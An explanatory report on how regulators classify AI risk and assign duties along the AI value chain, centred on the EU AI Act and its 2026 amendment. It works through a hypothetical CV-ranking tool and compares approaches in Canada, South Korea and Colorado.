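# How Regulators Classify AI Risk and Assess the Companies Along the AI Value Chain

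## What is being classified, and who are the actors?

AI regulation is the body of laws, official guidance and technical standards that govern how organisations build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of these rules depend on two judgements: how much risk a piece of AI carries, and what each company involved can and must do about it. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and EU legislators amended in July 2026. It takes its method from product safety law, under which a company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and more dangerous products face greater requirements.

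In a hypothetical case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A software vendor buys access to the model and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants' CVs against a job description. The vendor sells the tool under its own brand to a retailer in the EU, whose recruiters use it to decide whom to interview for shop jobs. An applicant ranked 340th out of 400 will probably never hear from a person. If the ranking was unfair, the cause might be the laboratory's training data, the vendor's instructions to the model, or the retailer's habit of reading only the top twenty CVs.

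### Risk and risk tiers

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). A rare but ruinous error and a frequent but minor one can therefore carry similar risk, though the Act has no formula for weighing probability against severity. For the CV tool, probability is roughly how often it ranks suitable people too low, and severity is how much missing out on a job harms them.

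Other frameworks define risk differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, compares several of them in the glossary to its 2026 *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The AI Act counts only harm, whether physical, psychological, societal or economic. The risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, follows the general risk standard ISO 31000 and counts good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a company using it could include both the recruiters' saved hours and the wrongly rejected applicants. The OECD's own definition covers harm that a company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through its business relationships. Under this definition, an unfair ranking is the retailer's risk even if the vendor wrote all the code.

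Nobody can measure the probability and severity of harm for every AI product before it goes on sale, so legislators sort products into risk tiers, legal classes that each carry their own set of duties. Tiers let a company work out its obligations in advance, and they spare low-risk products such as spam filters the most expensive duties. But tiers are coarse. A CV-screening tool that a bakery uses twice a year can land in the same tier as one that sifts a million applications, although their expected harm differs enormously.

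### Model, system and use

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. In a language model, this is a very large set of numbers together with the design that determines how to combine them. A system is a usable product built around one or more models. The vendor's tool, for example, combines the laboratory's model with an upload page, written instructions about what makes a good applicant, a filter that removes names, and a screen that displays the ranking. The use is what somebody does with the system, such as hiring shop staff.

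The law distinguishes models from systems less clearly than that description suggests. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of a model. The AI Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, but not an AI model in general. The international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines a model as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something else, such as a process or data. Sun and colleagues point out that this older definition fits a large language model badly, because it is hard to say what the model represents.

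Their own proposal is simpler. The model is the trained parameters and the architecture, and the system is the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under this definition, the vendor's instructions and name filter are part of the system. If the vendor retrained some of the parameters on the retailer's past hiring decisions, it would change the model.

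Courts and regulators have already had to deal with the distinction. In China's AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. The court faulted them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added around the model had elicited the content. Italy's data protection authority faced a harder problem in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the system but may well have left any personal data the model had absorbed in place.

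It can be just as hard to decide where a system ends. The appliedAI Institute, which trains companies in Germany to comply with the Act, gives the example of a recruitment platform with four AI features: a CV screener, a video-interview analyser, an assistant that drafts interview notes and a dashboard that summarises candidates' feedback. By themselves, the first two would be high-risk, the third would carry only transparency obligations, and the fourth would be low-risk. A customer that treats the platform as one system may apply the strictest rules to the feedback dashboard, while one that splits it too finely may miss a high-risk part. The institute advises customers to document and justify the boundary they choose, which is sensible but doesn't settle where the boundary legally lies.

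The AI Act considers how a system is used mainly through its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider's own sales materials therefore help determine the legal class of its product.

A law can assign risk tiers to uses, models or companies. For example, a rule about hiring software classifies a use, and a rule about models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power classifies a model. Entity-based regulation classifies a company by features such as its size or its spending on research.

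*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation should target uses. A program trained only to predict which applicants will perform well has one purpose, so a rule about the program is in effect a rule about hiring. A general-purpose model can rank CVs, write children's stories and debug code, and each use raises different concerns. These uses share only the model's technical features, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but which the paper considers poor proxies for harm. This seems right for hiring, since so much depends on what the retailer does with the ranking. The argument is weaker for a danger that is present in every product built on the model. The AI Act addresses that danger in a separate category, systemic risk, which covers large-scale risks specific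 to the most capable general-purpose models.

An assessor can also describe an AI system without assigning it a tier. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, published in 2022, has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. For the CV tool, an assessor would record that it affects job applicants who may have no way to opt out, operates in retail hiring, uses personal data from CVs as input, runs on a general-purpose language model, and produces a ranking that people then act on. The resulting profile carries no duties, but a legislator could still use it to decide which differences between systems ought to matter.

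### From chip to applicant

The AI value chain consists of the organisations that supply, build, adapt, sell and use an AI system, and the links between them. For the CV tool, it starts with the firms that make chips, the cloud companies that rent out computers and the suppliers of training data. The laboratory draws on all of them to train its model. The vendor buys access to the model, builds the tool and sells it, directly or through a reseller, to the retailer that uses it. The chain ends with the applicant, who has no contract with the laboratory or the vendor and bears most of the harm if the tool goes wrong.

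According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the OECD's 2026 guidance addresses three groups of companies along this chain. The first supplies inputs, and includes investors as well as hardware, cloud and data companies. The second designs, develops, deploys and monitors AI systems. The third uses AI, and includes companies that integrate it into their own operations, products and services. The vendor belongs to both the second and third groups because it develops a system and integrates someone else's AI into its product.

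The AI Act's main roles cover only part of the value chain. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies two kinds of value-chain actor under the Act: companies with a formal role, and suppliers of data, models and other components whose work affects compliance. Supplying the chips used to train a model does not by itself give a chip maker a formal role. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) lists the relationships the Act addresses, and two of them make up the CV case: the one between the general-purpose model provider and the high-risk system provider, and the one between the high-risk system provider and the deployer.

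### Who holds which role

The AI Act calls companies with a formal role "operators" and lists six kinds. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not anybody pays for it. Fabiano (2025) stresses in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* that the role depends on whose name is on the product, not on who wrote the code, so a company cannot shed it by outsourcing the work. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Fabiano reads "authority" as the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system, which the retailer has but the individual recruiter normally does not.

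The other four roles matter less for the CV tool. An importer is based in the EU and places on the EU market a system that bears the name of a company based elsewhere. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available, such as a reseller. An authorised representative is based in the EU and carries out a provider's obligations under a written mandate. The product manufacturer, a role that applies when AI is part of a physical product, is listed as an operator but has no definition of its own in Article 3. The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change these roles. In Article 3, it only changed the meaning of "safety component" and added definitions for smaller companies.

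The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is much looser. It defines "AI actors" as those who play an active role in the life cycle of an AI system, from planning and data collection to retirement. They are a subset of "stakeholders", which includes everyone involved in or affected by AI systems. ISO/IEC 22989 falls in between, with six roles: provider, producer, customer, partner, subject and relevant authority. *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), by the certification body Schellman, explains these roles for companies seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

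| In the CV example | EU AI Act | OECD | ISO/IEC 22989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Supplier, not an operator | Supplier of AI resources | AI partner |
| Laboratory | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | AI actor | AI producer, often also AI provider |
| Vendor | Provider of an AI system | AI actor | AI provider, and AI customer of the laboratory |
| Retailer | Deployer | AI actor | AI customer |
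| Applicant | Affected person, not an operator | Stakeholder, not an AI actor | AI subject |

The names for these actors, and what each name means, vary from one scheme to the next. The laboratory is a provider under the AI Act, whereas Schellman places companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic among the ISO producers. The term "deployer" is more confusing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, drew its definitions from US and Australian government standards, under which a deployer may be a company that builds AI into a product for its customers. That describes the vendor, which the AI Act treats as a provider. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) adopts an ISO/IEC definition of "user" that covers anyone who interacts with a system, which would include the recruiter.

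One company can also hold several roles at once. In Schellman's example, a firm that integrates OpenAI's GPT technology into its own service is both OpenAI's customer and its clients' provider. Similarly, under the AI Act, if the laboratory sold its own CV tool, it would be the provider of both the model and the system. If it also used the tool to hire engineers, it would be a deployer too. A retailer that commissioned a private tool and put it into service under its own name would be both provider and deployer of that system. A company's roles therefore depend on its relation to each product.

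### Two senses of capability

Regulators use a company's role to determine what it must do, which may be more than it is able to do. "Capability" here has two senses that are easily confused. Technical capability is what an organisation can build or run, which determines how much risk it can create. Risk-management capacity is the knowledge, control, staff and money it has for finding and reducing risk. The OECD's definition of "AI knowledge" mixes the two. It lists code, models and know-how alongside governance and processes, and adds managing risks at the end.

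A company's technical capability can differ greatly from its ability to control risk. Suppose the vendor has ten employees. Buying access to the laboratory's model quickly gives it much more technical capability, but it still has nobody who knows how to test a ranking for discrimination, and it probably can't see the training data. The retailer could not build such a tool, yet it alone controls whether a recruiter ever opens the CVs at the bottom of the list.

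Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the quality management that a provider of a high-risk system must run should be proportionate to the size of its organisation. A small vendor may keep simpler procedures, but every provider must still reach the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires.

### What "standard" can mean

People in the field call nearly all of the documents above standards, but only some are law. The AI Act is binding, and a company that breaks it faces penalties. Official guidelines, such as the European Commission's on the definition of an AI system, explain how an authority interprets the law, but they do not bind the courts. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) groups the work of the technical standards bodies with these guidelines and the codes of practice that the Commission's AI Office develops, because all of them turn general legal wording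 into specific instructions.

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Voluntary frameworks, such as the OECD's due diligence guidance and its Recommendation, do not have this legal effect, although the OECD calls the Recommendation the first "intergovernmental standard" on AI.

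ISO/IEC standards are also voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. If the vendor shows the retailer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the retailer learns something about how the vendor runs its business, but the certificate alone creates no presumption that the CV tool complies with the AI Act. Vendors have had little other evidence to offer. The European Union cited delays in preparing standards as one reason why compliance had been more burdensome than expected and why it had to amend the Act.

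## How does the EU sort AI systems by their use?

Under the AI Act, a provider classifies its own product by checking in turn whether it is an AI system, whether the Act bans what it does, whether it is high-risk, and whether it carries transparency duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes the results as four levels of risk (unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal) and puts the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU at the minimal level. No authority approves the classification in advance, but a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, can overturn it later.

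Article 6 sets the rules for classifying AI systems as high-risk and required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by a compliance vendor, the Commission extended the comment period by a month, to 23 July, and intends to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version appears to be out as of early December. The final guidelines will not bind the courts, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

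### AI systems and banned practices

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It can adapt after it goes into use but does not have to. Inference is the main feature that separates an AI system from ordinary software. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience follows a rule that a person wrote, so the Act does not cover it, even if the rule is unfair. The CV-ranking tool easily qualifies because it reads free text and works out an order that nobody specified in advance.

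The Act bans nine practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether individuals will commit crimes, scraping faces to build recognition databases, recognising emotions in workplaces and schools, using biometrics to deduce certain protected characteristics, and live remote biometric identification by police in public places. Several of these bans have exceptions.

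How the EU classifies emotion recognition software depends on its use. Software that infers emotions from faces is generally illegal when an employer uses it on staff, and high-risk when a shop uses it on customers. If the CV tool's vendor added a video interview that scored applicants' enthusiasm from their facial expressions, the ban would probably cover it.

The Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, added a ninth ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a "nudification" app, or by selling a general image generator that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. One image generator can therefore be banned while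 an equally capable one is allowed, depending on how well their providers control them.

### High risk through product safety law

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of the decision it helps to make. Article 6(1) deals with products, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, that are already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale. Many smart home appliances do not meet both conditions, so they are not classed as high-risk.

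A component is a "safety component" if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to property or to people's health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the house cold or increase the bill.

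EU legislators thought the original definition risked making too many systems high-risk, and the Omnibus narrowed it. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience, performance optimisation and similar functions. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the combustion software is still covered. Article 6(1b) does not mention property, so an optimiser whose failure could damage goods but hurt nobody seems to be excluded, even though the definition in Article 3 still covers property. The Commission's draft predates the amendment and does not address this.

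The Omnibus also changed the condition about outside assessment. A product no longer meets it if the assessment is required only because of something like radio interference that does not affect health and safety. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system, so the option is of little use until those exist.

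Even when a product's AI is high-risk, the Act may not apply to it directly. Annex I divides products into two sections. For those in Section A, such as toys and medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because the product law already has equivalent ones. For those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply mainly through the product laws. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, and the Commission must now write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

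### High risk through the list of uses

Article 6(2) covers AI systems that are high-risk because of the decisions they feed into. Annex III lists their uses under eight areas. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the list, which the Omnibus did not change.

| Area in Annex III | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive attributes, recognising emotions |
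| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply |
| Education and training | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, ranking emergency calls |
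| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend or become a victim |
| Migration and border control | Examining asylum and visa applications, assessing the risk a traveller poses |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges research and apply the law, influencing how people vote |

The entries on the high-risk list are narrower than the area names suggest, so a company in a listed area still has to compare its system with the exact wording. Software that prices life or health insurance for individuals is on the list, but software that prices car insurance is not. Credit scoring is on it, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. A system meant to sway voters is high-risk, while one that plans a campaign's leaflet rounds is not.

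High-risk systems face the most demanding requirements of any class the Act permits. Before the system goes on sale, the provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, write technical documentation, inform deployers, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### Intended purpose and general-purpose systems

Apart from the failure test for safety components, classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as falling outside that purpose. This distinction works well for a product with one use, but a general-purpose assistant has no single use, and its provider might hope to avoid the high-risk class by describing it vaguely.

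The draft guidelines would prevent that. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. The Commission considers this especially likely when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, advertising or market positioning promote them. The limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

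Suppose a company sells an office assistant for "every task in your business". Its website shows a manager asking the assistant to shortlist applicants, but its terms of service prohibit use in recruitment. On the Commission's reading, the assistant is high-risk. The company would have a much better case that it isn't if it removed the example, told customers in the manual not to use the assistant for hiring, and repeated the limit in its sales materials.

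This reading is hard to reconcile with the high-risk duties, which assume that the provider knows what its system is for. No single test can measure an assistant's accuracy at exam marking, asylum decisions and credit scoring. Most providers would presumably write firmer exclusions instead. A customer that used the assistant for hiring despite an exclusion might then become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

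A court might also find that the draft reads the Act too broadly, because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring hasn't specified it. But the alternative seems worse, because a provider could earn money from high-risk uses while disclaiming them in the small print.

### The four exceptions and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies when the system meets any one of four conditions.

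One condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. Recital 53 of the Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, gives the examples of turning unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicate applications.

A system also qualifies if it improves the result of an activity a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished document. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, the draft guidelines allow the system to refine what the person produced but not to suggest a substantially different outcome.

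Another condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from those patterns. A school could use one to flag marks that seem inconsistent with a teacher's usual grading. The provider must not intend the system to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.

The remaining condition covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching or translating files that a person will then assess. It is the easiest to abuse, because a provider can describe almost any recommendation as preparation for someone else's decision.

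The profiling rule limits that abuse. A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or behaviour. Profiling alone does not make an unlisted system high-risk. A shop that recommends shoes based on past purchases profiles its customers, but Annex III does not list shoe recommendations.

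### The CV tool in two versions

The ranking tool is an AI system, and it does nothing on the list of banned practices. Product safety law does not cover it, so Article 6(1) does not apply. However, Annex III lists systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those that analyse and filter applications or evaluate candidates, which fairly describes the tool.

The vendor cannot use the exceptions because its tool evaluates how well each applicant would do the job, which is profiling. The vendor might argue that the ranking only prepares for a recruiter's decision. However, Angene (2026), writing for the law firm DLA Piper in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that under the draft a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person has the final say. The retailer's recruiters read only the top 20 of 400 CVs, so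 the ranking alone eliminates the other 380 applicants.

A second version of the tool takes the same CVs and puts them into one layout, with education, jobs and skills always in the same place. It doesn't score candidates or leave out any information. The vendor could argue that this tool falls outside Annex III because it neither filters nor evaluates. Mondaq's *The EU's new high risk AI rulebook* gives this view some support, noting that under the draft an AI tool is not high-risk merely because an HR department uses it. A more cautious vendor would assume that the list covers anything meant for recruitment and rely on the exception for narrow procedural tasks. Turning unstructured CVs into structured ones is very close to the example of such a task in recital 53.

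Small changes could move the second version into the high-risk class. If it dropped jobs that it calculated to be irrelevant, it would influence what recruiters see. If it scored how well each applicant matched the vacancy, it would be profiling them. The vendor could also change the classification just by advertising the reformatter as a way to find the best candidates. Splitting the ranking into several linked systems would not avoid the high-risk class. According to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the draft denies the exceptions to complex configurations that materially influence high-risk decisions.

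### Checking the provider's own answer

A provider that relies on one of the exceptions must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must give the document to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database that the public can search. The EU kept the registration duty in the Omnibus but shortened the form, so the provider must still name the exception it relies on but no longer has to summarise its reasons. This saves the provider little work, because it must still write the full assessment. It also makes the database less useful, because outsiders can see which exception a provider claimed but can't judge its reasoning.

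Article 80 covers cases where a provider wrongly classifies its system as exempt from the high-risk category. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the system is high-risk, the authority orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline. It also informs the Commission and the other member states if the system is used outside its own country. A provider faces fines if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrected it in time can expect to avoid a fine under Article 80.

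The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If the laboratory sold a CV tool built on its own model, it would answer to the AI Office. The vendor would answer to a national authority because it uses another company's model.

The procedure in Article 80 applies only when a provider accepts that Annex III covers its system and then claims an exception. A vendor that decides Annex III does not cover its CV reformatter does not register it and need not document its reasoning under Article 6(4). An authority can still act under its general powers, but it must first learn that the product exists.

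### Transparency duties, or none

Article 50 requires companies to tell people about certain uses of AI. Someone who talks to a chatbot should know that it is a machine. Providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable as artificial, and deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output.

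A system can be subject to both high-risk and transparency requirements, although the Commission presents transparency as a level below high risk. If the vendor added a chatbot that interviewed applicants and fed their answers into the ranking, the whole tool would be high-risk, and the vendor would also have to make sure applicants knew they were talking to a machine.

All other AI systems fall into the lowest class, including spam filters and the AI in most video games. Almost no rules apply to this class, though the Commission describes it as having none. One that does apply is Article 4, which requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, and companies do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

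### How the list can change

Annex III will become outdated as people find new uses for AI, so Article 7 lets the Commission amend it without a new law. The Commission can add a use if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as the uses already on the list. The criteria include how widely people use the system, how much harm it has done, whether those affected can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. The Commission must also weigh likely benefits, even though the Act's definition of risk covers only harm. It can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as removing it does not lower the overall level of protection.

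The Commission can also add to or modify the four conditions in Article 6(3) if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if the evidence shows that the condition undermines protection. Parliament or the Council of member state governments can block any of these changes by objecting within three months, a period they can extend. The Commission's power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

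Only new legislation can add a ninth area. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers fits none of the existing eight, so the Commission could not put it on the list itself, however much harm it found. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of uses every year. The Commission must also report by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, on whether the Act needs new or wider areas.

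### When the high-risk rules apply

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators cited delays in writing the standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. CEN and CENELEC missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards, and published the first one, on quality management, only in October 2026.

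That history comes from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Official Journal, the authoritative record, dates Parliament's position on the Omnibus to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the regulation to 8 July. The timeline instead states that Parliament and the Council adopted it on 29 May. The European Union published the text on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

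The new dates matter even more for systems already on sale. The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawful sale before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the vendor sells its ranking tool to a single customer in November 2027, it can keep selling that tool for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption therefore favours vendors that leave their products unchanged, since a vendor that keeps improving its tool could lose the exemption with its first major redesign, while a competitor that never fixes an unfair ranking could keep it indefinitely.

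## How do other countries sort AI systems by their use?

Legislators elsewhere worry about much the same decisions as the EU, above all those about jobs, credit, schooling and public benefits, but they differ in how they choose which systems need extra rules. Canada's government uses a scored questionnaire. South Korea combines a list of sectors with a judgement about impact, and Colorado considers how much a system's output affected a decision. Vietnam and Brazil stay closer to the EU's tiers, while the UK mostly relies on existing regulators.

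### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. This requirement comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a set of internal government rules. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025). An administrative decision is roughly any official decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The directive does not cover private companies. A bill that would have regulated high-impact AI in business lapsed in January 2025, so a Canadian shop can use the CV-ranking tool without completing the assessment.

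The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, which add up to a raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultations, data quality checks, audit trails and privacy safeguards. A department deducts 15% from its raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

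Suppose a department builds a system that recommends which disability benefit claims to refuse, and its answers produce these invented scores:

| Risk area | Maximum | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 26 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 92 |

The raw score of 92 is 54.4% of 169, which puts the system at Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points (80.5%), it gets a 15% deduction, which lowers the score to 78.2, or 46.3% of 169, and moves the system to Level II. With 61 points (79.2%), the department would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III.

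Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level II system could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III, a human had to make the final decision, and the department's most senior official had to approve the system. The government has since revised the directive, but it still requires more human involvement at higher levels.

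The deduction can lower a system's level only if its raw score is near the bottom of that level. A raw score between 51% and about 59% can fall from Level III to Level II, but a system at 60% stays at Level III however well the department manages it. The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points, only 36% of the total, so a system with full marks there and none elsewhere would be at Level II. Few real systems would score like that, but the other 64% of the points come from things like data sources and project design.

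The most worrying rule requires a department that doesn't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation, because departments get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm. For risk, however, it means a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its system. If 8 of the benefits system's 92 points depended on facts about a supplier's algorithm that the department couldn't find out, the raw score would be 84, or 49.7%, and the system would be at Level II even without mitigation.

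Publication is the main safeguard against departments scoring their own systems too favourably. A department completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, publishes the final results, and must update them when the system changes. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives one system used in managing benefit claims a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The system got no deduction and was at Level I, which requires neither peer review nor notice to clients. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses these published assessments to find out how government systems affect decisions about his clients.

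Officials also keep changing the questions. An earlier version of the tool had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. Changing the questions lets officials fix faults without new legislation, but it means scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

### South Korea's high-impact AI

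South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to private companies. An AI system is "high-impact" if it both operates in a listed sector and may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives energy, healthcare, nuclear power, transport and education as examples of these sectors. The Act also lists hiring and loan screening, so the CV tool probably qualifies. The second condition excludes trivial uses within a listed sector. For example, a program that orders a hospital's bed linen is used in healthcare but is unlikely to endanger anyone.

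A company must work out before deployment whether its AI is high-impact. If it isn't sure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. The ministry considers the area of use, the severity of the risk and the potential to infringe fundamental rights. The November 2025 draft of the Enforcement Decree, which fills in the details of the Act, required the ministry to reply within 30 days, according to The Asia Business Daily. The CV tool's vendor could therefore get an official view before selling the tool, whereas under the EU procedure it has to decide alone.

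The weakness is that the ministry sees only the cases companies bring to it. A vendor that suspects the answer will be "yes" has little reason to ask, especially at first, because the government planned at least a year of guidance before imposing any fines.

Operators of high-impact AI must explain its results and the main criteria behind them, summarise the training data, make a plan to protect users, provide for human oversight, and keep records. They must also "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, which is a less strict requirement.

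Before the category took effect, some critics said it was too broad and others said the regulation was too weak. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology think tank ITIF, criticized broad definitions that cover ordinary tools. Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Both criticisms could be right, because a law can cover a harmless homework app and still require very little of a dangerous system.

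### Colorado's consequential decisions

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but the law never took effect. The governor signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old law was due to start. The legislature dropped the class of "high-risk" AI systems. It also dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

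The new law covers technology that processes personal data if its output "materially influences" a "consequential decision." A consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. Some decisions about prices and terms also count if they are likely to limit access. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

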